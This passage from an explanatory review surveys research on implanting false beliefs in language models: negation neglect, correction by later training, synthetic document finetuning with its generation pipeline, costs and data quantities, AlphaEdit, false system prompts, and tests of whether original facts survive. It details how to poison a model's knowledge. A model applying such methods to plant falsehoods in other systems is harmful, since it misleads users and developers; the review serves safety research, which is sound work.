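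Documents that also stated the true answer had a smaller effect, but belief in the falsehood still reached 39.9%. This is a little like the warehouse fire experiment, where giving people a replacement cause reduced their reliance on the paint and gas more than a denial alone did. The similarity may be superficial, since a model trained on both answers could simply learn to give either.

Negation did work when it was part of the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the race". A likely reason is that models learn by predicting tokens, and the tokens in that sentence include "did not win". If the warning is in a separate sentence, the model still has to predict all the sentences in which Sheeran wins, and learning that he won makes them easier to predict, with or without a warning nearby.

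Mayne and colleagues' explanation, as summarised in *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), is that models are biased towards representing the claims in their training documents as true. Models could in principle learn both the story and that it is false, but they argue that this solution is unstable and that further training moves models away from it.

Penman's experiments give some evidence on both parts. He trained Qwen3-8B on two of the six scenarios and on documents about invented novelists and other invented subjects, then measured how often the model's answers treated the claims as false.

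| Subject of the documents | Treated as false, no warnings | Treated as false, with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22% | 22% |
| A fictional dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% |

The invented novelists are the clearest case. The model had no earlier knowledge of them that could contradict the documents, so it could learn that they were fictional only from the warnings, and it almost never did. (The 30% for the dentist is very uncertain and does not show that warnings backfire.)

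Penman also showed that the model can learn a story as fiction. In one method, he trained it on both the documents and answers from a copy that had been told the story was invented. The model then treated the claims about Sheeran and the dentist as false in at least 90% of its answers. With a second method, which changed the weight updates directly, the figure was 76–94% across the four sets of subjects. Both results support the idea that a stable solution exists and that ordinary training fails to find or keep it.

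The evidence for instability is weaker. In ordinary training, models drifted towards believing the false documents as they trained on more of them, with or without warnings. Instability would explain this, but the same drift would occur if the models never learned from the warnings. Penman's second method prevented the drift for 656 training steps, but it corrected the updates from the false documents throughout, so it does not show what would happen after the correction stopped.

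Penman tentatively suggests another cause, that a warning contains far fewer tokens than the document it describes. Slocum and colleagues had already tried a short disclaimer, a more conspicuous one and a several-sentence preamble listing the false details. None of them reduced belief in plausible falsehoods, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause, though even the longest preamble was presumably much shorter than the document. The models did not learn from the disclaimers even though, when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, they easily noticed them and recognised that the contents were false.

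The disclaimers did reduce belief in the most blatant falsehoods. Penman found no benefit from disclaimers for the claim that Sheeran won a gold medal, though it is also a blatant falsehood. The experiments used different models and documents, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

Slocum and colleagues found one instruction that kept a model from believing falsehoods it was trained on. They trained the model on conversations in which it was told that certain facts were false and that it must pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the model went back to the true answers. They suggest that this training changes how the model plays a role but does not change its ordinary answers. A simpler description is that the model learned to give the false answer when told to pretend. The same instruction at the top of a document reduced belief but did not always prevent it.

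Models can learn from a label when the rest of the training data makes it useful. In an experiment from *Taken out of context* (2023), a model read conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two fictitious news sources, along with unattributed descriptions that matched one source more often than the other. The model learned to follow the more reliable source. A warning at the top of a document has no such supporting evidence. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes making models resistant to misinformation by training them on small doses of it, with each falsehood marked as false and paired with the correct information. Negation Neglect suggests that the mark would do little and that most of the benefit would have to come from the correct information. The same finding limits what a developer can disclose to a model by labelling the falsehoods in its training data.

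Retracted scientific papers are a real-world example of the same problem. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models on 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access and were given only titles and abstracts. They classified 82–88% of the papers as not retracted. The models tended to identify the same papers as retracted and wrongly reported a retraction for only about 0.1% of other articles, so they were not guessing. Many of the wrong answers stated that the abstract contained no sign of a retraction, as if the model had relied on the text rather than its training. It is unclear how often the training data mentioned each retraction, and Thelwall did not test whether the models still relied on the papers' findings.

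### Truthful training after false training

A developer can also correct a falsehood with a later round of training, which is closer to the order of events in the warehouse experiment. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tried this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* and measured the models' decisions as well as their answers. They first trained eight models on short false statements about the capitals of certain countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements per country. They trained control models on the same number of true statements.

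The decisions came from a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asked whether the capital was among four of the cities, and the program chose the city that best fitted the answers. The model did not see the full set of cities and had not been trained on examples of the game.

The models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time in direct tests, but in the game their answers led the program to it in only 2.7–21.3% of rounds. This was 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than the controls' answers did. Six of the eight models still led the program to the true capital in more than three quarters of rounds.

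The original fact thus seems to have guided most of the decisions. However, the game is designed partly so that one wrong answer cannot change the program's choice. At least the smaller Qwen models were also still trained on true statements about the same capitals during the false training. The false statements followed five short templates, so a model could learn to complete those sentences without connecting the false capital to much else.

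Another test supports this last possibility. Tian and Rizoiu asked three of the small models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. The models gave an answer that fitted the false city on 63 of 231 questions when they had to name the capital first, but only once when they gave just the final answer. Stating the falsehood seems to have led the models to use it in their reasoning. The true answers are less informative because a model can give a country's currency without using its capital.

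In the main correction experiment, Tian and Rizoiu first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with false statements in place of the true ones, then trained it on the true statements. Afterwards, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but the game reached the right city in only 10.8% of rounds, slightly worse than random guessing. Control models given the same correction without the false training scored 88.4%.

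Retraining after the false statements apparently damaged the models' ability to use their knowledge in the game without making them reason from the falsehood, though the result resembles continued influence. The game ended on the false capital in 25 of 825 rounds, whereas random guessing would have ended there about 100 times. The corrected models' yes-or-no answers were close to random, even on questions with the same answer for both capitals. Before the correction, the same models had reached the right city in 81.1–93.5% of rounds.

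The result was also specific to that experiment. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the corrected model reached the right city in 82.7% of rounds. Tests with other models were hard to interpret because the control models often also lost the ability to play.

A second study in the same paper used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken action against 183 people over a range of bushfire-related offences and charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, small models produced the claim of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so the claim often appeared without its most recognisable detail.

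Tian and Rizoiu used the corrected posts only as a comparison and never retrained these models on a correction. They did put a correction in the prompt, and when it explained the difference between the kinds of police action, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers.

### Comparison with the human experiments

The table sets the main studies beside the warehouse experiment.

| Study | Correction | Does the correction register? | Do conclusions follow the falsehood? | Comparison without the falsehood |
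|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse fire, people | A later message withdraws the report | Yes, over 90% recall it | Often | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | The prompt replaces an old value | Yes, a classifier can read the new value | Not in the decision test | Yes, in most tests |
| Feng and colleagues | A general instruction to fix errors | In about half of cases | In 31% of cases | Yes |
| Mayne and colleagues | Warnings in the training documents | Rarely | Answers mostly treat the claim as true | Yes, the model before training |
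| Thelwall | Retraction of a published paper | For 12–18% of papers | Not tested | No |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | Later training on true statements | Yes, direct answers recover | Rarely, though many are wrong | Yes |

Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with capitals comes closest to the design used with people. It presents the falsehood before the correction, tests direct answers and decisions separately, and includes models that never saw the falsehood. The main difference is that the later training states the truth without saying that the earlier statements were wrong. A person in the equivalent experiment would read that the closet held paint and later that it was empty, with no sign that the second message was a correction.

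The other studies resemble the human design but do not match it. In Guo and colleagues' prompts, the old information is out of date rather than false. Feng and colleagues give no specific correction, and Thelwall does not test inference. In Negation Neglect, the warning comes with the claim, and the model fails to learn the warning. Such a model is more like the Listerine users who may never have noticed the retraction than the warehouse readers, who remembered the correction.

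## How a false belief is trained into a language model

Tian and Rizoiu's models learned false capitals from a few sentence templates and seldom relied on these falsehoods outside direct questions. *Synthetic document finetuning* (SDF) is a more thorough method. A developer uses one language model to write tens of thousands of documents that treat a falsehood as true, then trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Researchers can also use SDF to study how models act on particular beliefs. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes using it often, with a few changes to the standard procedure, in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*.

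### From one falsehood to 40,000 documents

Wang and colleagues begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the falsehood is true. Slocum and colleagues used one such description to support the invented claim that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices that match numbers in the Fibonacci sequence. In it, a fictitious Dr Elena Marconi discovers the effect, brain scans and a study of 14 million trades support it, and a hedge fund uses it to improve its predictions.

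Such details make the claim more believable and settle questions that it leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of a year might change, and documents written without a shared description could contradict each other about it.

A language model then turns the description into documents. It lists the key facts and, for each one, types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbook chapters. It plans specific documents of each type and writes them in full, then criticises and revises each one.

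Sutradhar and Roger use a more recent version of the method, in which one model proposes 18 types of document for each falsehood. A second model writes the documents in six styles and at three lengths, and presents the falsehood in four ways, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. Together, these choices allow 1,296 combinations. A final edit removes hedging and any allusion to the original fact, so the documents never explicitly deny it.

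Slocum and colleagues generated documents that average about 500 tokens, so a set of 40,000 documents contains about 20 million tokens. Writing them cost about $80 per falsehood with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with a cheaper model.

Slocum and colleagues mix the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic one. The model gets the tag as input but does not learn to produce it. Both steps are meant to stop the model from bringing up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. The model can learn to write about the subject when the tag is present instead of everywhere. In other respects, the training works like pretraining.

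Slocum and colleagues do not adjust all 70 billion weights of their main model, Llama 3.3 70B. They use a common shortcut called LoRA, which keeps each large matrix of weights W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product represents the change:

W′ = W + BA.

The number of columns in B, called the *rank*, limits how complex the change can be. For an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix, a rank of 64 means training about 1 million numbers instead of 64 million. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64, but even rank 1 implanted falsehoods strongly when they trained on the documents ten times instead of once. That such a small change can work weakly suggests that it redirects the model's answers rather than removing the original fact. Wang and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights worked better than LoRA for the least plausible falsehoods.

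### What the documents need

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief in the falsehood. They corrected this in June 2025 after finding a bug. The model that wrote the first drafts had not received the description of the false world, so the drafts were sometimes inconsistent with it, and revision had been correcting those inconsistencies. After they fixed the bug, revision gave a more modest benefit.

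Slocum and colleagues had Claude improve deliberately poor drafts of the training documents, one feature at a time. Making the drafts consistent with the description of the falsehood, or having them state it more directly, strengthened the model's belief a lot. Making them more realistic helped much less. One round of revision increased belief, but a second left it unchanged or slightly lower.

Realism seems to matter little in other ways too. The original Llama model rated Slocum and colleagues' documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' article about SDF before implanting a falsehood, and the implanting worked as well as it did without that training. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about real events roughly as well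 as the same amount of genuine news text.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the apparent authority of the sources, rewriting the documents to cite famous institutions, believable invented ones or none, but this barely changed belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic. The training documents contained nothing to show which sources deserved trust, unlike those in *Taken out of context*, where the model learned to follow the more reliable of two sources.

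### Four measures of belief

Wang and colleagues test belief with four kinds of question. All four scores rise as the model's answers move towards the implanted fact.

*Knowledge questions* offer four answers, one of which fits the implanted fact. The original fact may not be among them, so a high score shows that the model has learned the falsehood, but not that the model prefers it to the truth. Models that had never seen the documents scored above the 25% expected from guessing, because the wording sometimes contained clues to the answer.

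In *forced choice*, the model chooses between the implanted fact and the original one, such as 450°F and 350°F. *Open questions* have no answer options, and another language model judges which account the answer fits better. *Comparison* gives the model full descriptions of both worlds and asks it to reason about which is more likely to be real.

The tests differ in whether they draw attention to the conflict and whether they let the model reason before answering. The comparison test does both, so it is the hardest for an implanted fact to pass. Wang and colleagues expect both conditions to be common, since a model working on a long task may come across the truth and reason about it.

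Most of these questions are about the fact itself, so Slocum and colleagues' indirect tasks, such as the bakery budget, are more like the questions about the warehouse fire.

### Plausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 falsehoods into four classes by how strongly they conflict with the model's existing knowledge. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training data ends.

| Class | What the falsehood conflicts with | Example |
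|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | Nothing in the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Before cutoff | Reports of a particular event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the breakaway LIV league in 2022 |
| Subtle | Specialist knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Basic, widely known facts | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

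Less plausible falsehoods are harder to implant. Wang and colleagues classified falsehoods similarly but without the subtle class, and their comparison score fell steadily from events after the cutoff to egregious falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF worked for most falsehoods but that egregious ones were fragile when someone challenged them.

Results for the after-cutoff class provide little evidence about residual influence, because the model has no original fact to overwrite. The model also treated some of these falsehoods as likely before any finetuning. Slocum and colleagues chose newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so a false account in which the event never happened could look more plausible than the truth. One falsehood was that the Syrian government crushed the December 2024 uprising, which in fact overthrew the government.

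The researchers assigned the classes by judgement, but a measurement made before training also predicts how well SDF will work. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model gave to the false option in forced-choice questions. For most measures of belief, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between falsehoods after training. The model's ratings of each falsehood's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 24 falsehoods. A developer could make the same measurement with little compute before generating any documents.

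### Variety, quantity and model size

To test the effect of document variety, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Variety made little difference to performance on direct questions, but greatly improved it on questions where the implanted fact mattered indirectly.

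A model trained on repetitive text, like Tian and Rizoiu's, may therefore seem to show the same continued influence as people only because the text never connected the falsehood to anything else.

The scores on indirect questions could also overstate how often a model reasons from the original fact. For questions about what follows from a fact, Slocum and colleagues told the judge to count an answer as fitting the original fact if it was consistent with that fact and never mentioned the falsehood. An answer that used neither the fact nor the falsehood could therefore count as fitting the fact.

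Belief also increases with the amount of training text. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Belief in plausible falsehoods was well established by 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious ones kept increasing with more.

The researchers could repeat a smaller set of documents in place of some of the new text, but only for plausible falsehoods. One egregious falsehood was that programmers routinely skip code marked with an "ignore below" comment. When the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the same amount of training, the model's belief in this claim fell from 80% to 50% on open-ended questions.

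Larger models seem to accept falsehoods at least as readily as smaller ones, even though they know more. Slocum and colleagues implanted six falsehoods in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights and found that belief stayed level or rose with size. They suggest that larger models generalise better from the same documents. Wang and colleagues found roughly constant belief in egregious falsehoods across three Claude models of increasing capability.

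These results are encouraging for developers who want to use SDF, but all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable models might notice contradictions that these missed. Slocum and colleagues also refined their method on Llama 3 70B, the model in which it worked best.

### Editing weights and writing false prompts

SDF changes a model through thousands of examples. *Local editing* instead tries to find where the model stores a particular association and change it directly. Slocum and colleagues tested a recent method called AlphaEdit, which treats a layer of the model as a lookup table. The internal activity for a subject, such as "the optimal temperature for baking cakes", acts as a key k. Multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix W produces a value that leads the model towards "350°F". AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ such that

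(W + Δ)k ≈ v* and ΔK₀ = 0,

where v* is a value that leads to "450°F" and K₀ is a collection of keys from other text, in this case 20,000 samples from Wikipedia. The second condition keeps the layer's output for those keys the same, which protects the model's other knowledge.

AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test. It often implanted one detail or consequence of a falsehood without producing a consistent belief. The method needs short statements that link a subject to an object, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into many claims. A short claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the missing context makes the key less precise, because the activity at the end of the subject also reflects the words before it. Using more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help.

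The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage, because its design suits single associations rather than whole narratives. But overwriting hazardous knowledge would usually require changing many connected facts, and an edit that preserves everything else the model knows may also preserve knowledge that supports the original fact.

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and put the falsehood in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 prompts that were as convincing as possible and used the most effective one, which worked better than pasting in the full description of the false world. The model used the falsehood in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, often about as much as after SDF, but its belief dropped sharply when they told it to examine what it really believed. Wang and colleagues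 found that a simpler prompt matched or beat SDF for plausible falsehoods but did much worse for egregious ones.

Adding a false prompt to a model already trained with SDF did not reliably strengthen the model's belief, and it significantly weakened its belief in egregious falsehoods. Prompts also offer no protection once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone running the model can leave the prompt out.

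### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the depth of SDF. Standard SDF needs a new training run for each set of falsehoods. They wanted a single model that would treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew.

The researchers generated documents about thousands of different falsehoods and put the relevant falsehood in the marked part of the prompt before each document. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the document but not the prompt. They also included documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the marking as a sign of falsehood. The rest of the training data was ordinary questions with the marked part empty, missing or irrelevant.

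The training also made models more likely to believe falsehoods that were not in the training data. One model, told in the prompt that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, "remembered" this and calculated that the company was 28 years old in 2023. On simple questions, belief in new falsehoods rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase beyond the first 100 falsehoods added about 10 percentage points. Adding more documents about each falsehood helped little beyond about 100 documents per falsehood.

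The new falsehoods came from the same generator as the training falsehoods, which made the test easier. On falsehoods from two public datasets, the model acted on the claim without citing the prompt about 16% of the time after training on 100 falsehoods and 60% after training on 4,000. On the researchers' own falsehoods, it did so 54% and 76% of the time.

When a user disputed the claim, belief was also weaker than after standard SDF. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of responses followed the falsehood, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt. This model had mostly learned to follow the marked text rather than treat it as its own knowledge.

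Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the smaller model for acting on a falsehood without mentioning its source. After this training, the model matched standard SDF on some tests, but they acknowledge that the reward may have taught it only to stop mentioning the prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a research tool rather than something for deployed models, and it is not a way to overwrite hazardous knowledge. They deliberately chose training settings that left the model's beliefs unchanged when the prompt contained no falsehood, so the original fact remains available. Their results show that a model can act on a falsehood in indirect tasks while keeping the original fact for other occasions, so acting on the falsehood is weak evidence that training has replaced the fact.

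### How much false text it takes

SDF documents are all false. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) studied the effect of training on a mix of true and false texts. They continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, on texts about 52 well-established facts. Some texts gave the correct answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, for example that the tiger is the fastest animal.

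| Share of texts that were false | Share of answers that gave the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

Ambiguous answers stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout. The models mostly switched from the correct answer to the false one instead of becoming less certain.

The researchers also tracked each model's preference during training with the difference

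ΔLL = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(false answer | question).

A positive value means that the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the false one. At −2.3, it assigns the false answer about ten times the probability of the correct one. Preferences tended to stay stable for long periods and then flip abruptly. When all the texts were false, preferences shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps. At the stated batch size, that is at most a million tokens across all 52 facts.

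The percentages in the table are shares of the texts about these particular facts, not of all the training data, so they do not mean that half of a model's training data must be false before it adopts a falsehood. A model trained on 10% false texts was also trained on nine true texts for every false one, and these presumably reinforced the original fact. A developer who wanted to overwrite a fact would leave out the true texts, so the last row is the most relevant. Even in that row, more than a third of the answers did not give the falsehood.

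The effect was also weaker when Churina and colleagues asked their questions in Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers than before, but their answers were more often ambiguous than false. Slocum and colleagues, who also trained only on English documents, found no loss of belief in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Their larger model and more varied documents may explain the difference, but neither study tested this.

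### Which class hazardous facts resemble

None of the 24 falsehoods in Slocum and colleagues' main experiments concerned a hazardous subject, so their results are only indirect evidence here. False versions of hazardous knowledge seem closest to the subtle class, because hazardous knowledge is usually technical and a false version could seem reasonable to anyone but a specialist. If so, SDF should implant them fairly well.

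However, several of the subtle falsehoods describe an invented phenomenon instead of replacing a fact that the model had learned well. Before it was trained on them, the model presumably had no firm belief about whether Fibonacci ratios influence traders. Overwriting a hazardous fact is worthwhile only when the model has learned it well enough to help someone use it, so such facts may be harder to overwrite than these examples suggest.

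Technical facts also vary in how much else depends on them. An arbitrary detail, such as a quantity the model could not work out from general principles, may resemble the events before the cutoff, since little else the model knows would contradict a false value. A falsehood about how a basic chemical or biological process works would be closer to the cubic law of gravity.

The subject alone does not determine the class. Slocum and colleagues class baking cakes at 450°F as egregious, along with the other bad baking advice in the same description, although it sounds like a minor technical error. Recipes giving the correct temperature are very common in training data, whereas accurate accounts of hazardous procedures are presumably much rarer, so hazardous facts should be easier to displace. In Churina and colleagues' results, however, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones,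 though they tested only 52 facts in small models.

A developer could use the forced-choice measurement to choose a falsehood to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability. But a plausible falsehood may stay close to the truth and leave usable details in place. One of the false instructions in Wang and colleagues' trial on hazardous subjects described an incendiary weapon made mostly from harmless kitchen ingredients. This removes nearly all the useful detail, but it is implausible given the basic chemistry a model may have learned.

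## Whether the original fact still shapes answers and reasoning

Overwriting a fact is useful to a developer only if the model relies on the falsehood in tasks that never mention it, and keeps relying on it when someone questions the answer. Slocum and colleagues tested both with their 24 falsehoods, implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They also asked the original Llama the same questions to measure how often its answers fit a falsehood without the training.

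### Tasks that depend on the implanted fact

Some of the questions were practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Others were about a direct consequence of the falsehood, such as the heat-safety rules a commercial bakery needs. A third group required rough estimates, such as the bakery's maintenance budget, that depended on the falsehood only through several steps of reasoning.

In practical tasks, the overwritten models usually used the falsehood, although less often when it was egregious. They also used it to answer more indirect questions. The model trained on the claim about traders and Fibonacci numbers built that claim into a trading program it was asked to repair. When asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, it recommended them and cited the invented studies. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers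 are to find planets around other stars.

The results of these tasks are evidence against a close parallel with the warehouse fire experiments. If the original fact still guided a model's inferences, the way the paint and gas guided the students' inferences, the tasks should have revealed it, and for most falsehoods they did not.

However, a model may cite a falsehood without fully reasoning from it. Slocum and colleagues published three models' answers to a question about the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The overwritten model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. A model that had the falsehood only in its prompt also cited the research but estimated $23 million. A model edited with AlphaEdit gave almost the same estimate as the prompted model without mentioning the research. This is only one example, but the falsehood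 in the prompt seems to have affected the explanation more than the result. The judge looked for specific details of the true or false account, so the scores mainly reflect which account a model cites.

### Warnings, criticism and debate

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models in several ways, including with three versions of the warning described earlier. The mildest told the model to scrutinise its knowledge, the next added that its recent answers had supported a false belief, and the strongest said that the model had just been finetuned on something false. More explicit warnings lowered belief slightly more.

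In another test, the researchers gave the model an answer that fitted the falsehood, said that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked for the error and a new answer. With plausible falsehoods, the overwritten models usually missed the error. For example, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment on abortion in August 2022, but one model had learned that they passed it. It disputed a detail about whether a resulting ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Asking for the error worked much better with egregious falsehoods, where it often brought back the true answer.

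The models also held to most falsehoods through a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, often defending them with details from the false account. The published debate about Kansas was a fairly easy test, though. Claude questioned how such a narrow victory could have had such immediate effects but never said that voters had rejected the amendment, so the model could defend the story without comparing it with what really happened.

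The models also stuck to a falsehood when told about real-world facts that conflicted with it, often replying that the matter required a "nuanced understanding". Surrounding a question with up to ten unrelated clauses made no difference either, which suggests that the models had not simply learned to produce the false answer whenever a keyword appeared.

One challenge did substantially reduce belief in the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues placed the model in the middle of a task in which a web search returned a full account of the truth. When the same search returned the false account to the original Llama, which had never been overwritten, that model moved towards the falsehood about as far as the overwritten model had moved towards the truth, for most types of fact. Models seem to follow detailed, authoritative text whether or not it is true, so an overwritten model's return to the truth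 after reading such text is weak evidence that it remembered the original fact.

A similar problem affects tests of whether a model can identify a false belief. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Models trained on the synthetic documents alone sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told that the new information was true. The subject had become prominent in their answers, so naming it did not show that they recognised the claim as false. Models almost never named the subject when the training mixed in web pages and tagged the documents.

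### Longer reasoning

A model might also recover the original fact if it reasoned for long enough. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They asked for up to 30 reasoning steps, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, or forced it to use an exact number of tokens. In every case, they told it to think critically and look for contradictions.

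None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the falsehoods, even in the comparison test, where the model reads full accounts of both the true and false worlds. In each class of claims, the model switched between the truth and the falsehood while reasoning in at most 10% of responses. It usually switched to the truth for egregious claims and to the falsehood for more plausible ones.

The original fact sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning. One response about cakes discussed both temperatures and described 350°F as common advice, but after almost 1,000 tokens it still gave 450°F as the answer. This is residual influence in the broad sense, since the original fact affected the reasoning but not the answer. However, some of that influence may have come from the false documents. Words such as "surprising" and "unconventional" were more common in them than in ordinary web text, and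 a document that presents 450°F as surprising may well mention the usual temperature.

The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself. Newer models can reason usefully for much longer, so they might find contradictions that Qwen3-32B missed. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training does not currently reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs, but that this could change.

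### The inverse-cube law of gravity

The clearest behavioural sign of an original fact surviving comes from the false law of gravity. Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The implanted law replaces r² with r³. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one.

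Both overwritten models used the false r³ law to solve problems. Wang and colleagues' Claude 3.5 Haiku then recognised the true law when shown both versions, and Slocum and colleagues' Llama found the error in a text that stated the false one. The Llama test is more informative about what the model retained, because the prompt did not include the true law and the model had to find the error using knowledge in its weights.

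A model that knows how long the Martian year is could reject the false law without remembering Newton's. For planets in roughly circular orbits, the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the distance from the Sun under Newton's law, and to the fourth power of that distance under the false one. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so Newton's law gives the correct Martian year of 1.88 Earth years, while the false law gives 2.32. Newton's law is so common in training data that memory is the more likely explanation, but these experiments cannot rule out that the model inferred the error from other facts.

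People in the continued influence experiments acknowledge the newer information when asked about it but still reason from the older information. The gravity models, by contrast, acknowledged the older information when there was reason to check, but used the newer information in their reasoning.

The cases look more alike when compared by which information was true rather than which came first. The students and the models both drew conclusions from a falsehood that they could reject on closer examination. They probably relied on the falsehood for different reasons, since the paint and gas explained the fire, whereas the models had been trained recently and extensively on the false law.

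A direct question was not enough to bring back the true law of gravity. Models trained on egregious falsehoods tended to choose the implanted fact over the true one when they had to answer without reasoning, but they returned to the truth when the task required them to evaluate the claim. Overwritten models generally did poorly in the comparison test with egregious falsehoods, not only the one about gravity. If hazardous facts are more like the subtle class, as the previous section suggested, they may return less easily than the true law of gravity did.

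### Answers that the scores leave out

The implanted belief rate can hide partial influence because it excludes ambiguous responses. Let f be the number of responses that fit the implanted fact, t the number that fit the original fact, and m the number that mix the two. If the judge discards the mixed responses,

implanted belief rate = f / (f + t).

Suppose f is 60, t is 10 and m is 30. The rate is 60/70, or 86%, although the original fact appears in 40 of the 100 responses. A model that usually hedged between the two facts could therefore score the same as one that almost never mentioned the original.

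Slocum and colleagues also gave the judge different instructions for different kinds of question.

| Type of question | Response that mixes both accounts | Response that mentions neither |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and open-ended | Discarded | Discarded |
| Practical task | Counted for the dominant account, if there is one | Discarded |
| Causal implication | Discarded if it could support either account | Usually counted for the original fact |
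| Rough estimate | Counted for the dominant account, if there is one | Discarded |

Under these instructions, a recipe that bakes a cake at 450°F but uses room-temperature butter could count entirely for the implanted fact, even though it keeps half of the original advice. A response about bakery costs that never mentions temperature would count for the original fact if graded as a causal implication, but would not count at all if graded as an estimate. The scores are therefore suitable for comparing methods on the same test, but less so for measuring how much of the original fact remains.

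Johnson and Seifert's scoring of the warehouse answers was closer to what is needed. The equivalent for a model would be to count references to the original fact in all responses, including mixed ones, and compare the total with that of a control model that never learned the fact.

### Belief and role-play

A model could get a perfect score and still retain the original fact, because it might be treating the false documents as fiction and answering in line with them.

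Slocum and colleagues told the original Llama to pretend that the false account was true. It scored well on open questions and forced choice, so high scores on those tests cannot show whether a model believes the account or is pretending. When they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, it endorsed the false account much less, whereas the overwritten models kept endorsing all but the least plausible falsehoods.

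Another test used situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model that is only pretending to believe a falsehood should stop in these situations, because its usual training discourages harmful answers. For subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, the model prompted to pretend gave the false answer much less often than the overwritten model. This is fairly good evidence that the overwritten model was not pretending in the way a prompted model does, but it assumes that avoiding harm takes priority over the role. A pretending model might instead stay in its role or fail to detect the danger.

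Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why the distinction is hard to draw. They told Google's Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini abandon this identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In separate, more obviously fictional scenarios, models almost always returned to their real identity when told they could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that some prompts may change what a model believes while others only make it play a role, and that a model's behaviour in one context is an unreliable guide to its beliefs in another.

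The objection has less force against SDF than against prompting, because the test prompts contain no instruction to play a role. SDF scores are also more informative than those from Sutradhar and Roger's reward training, because SDF does not train the model on the behaviour that the tests measure. But the subject of a question could still cue the model to play a role. A model might have learned to give one set of answers about cakes in ordinary conversation and another when asked to evaluate a claim. The gravity models behaved in roughly this way, whether that is described as role-play or as weak belief.

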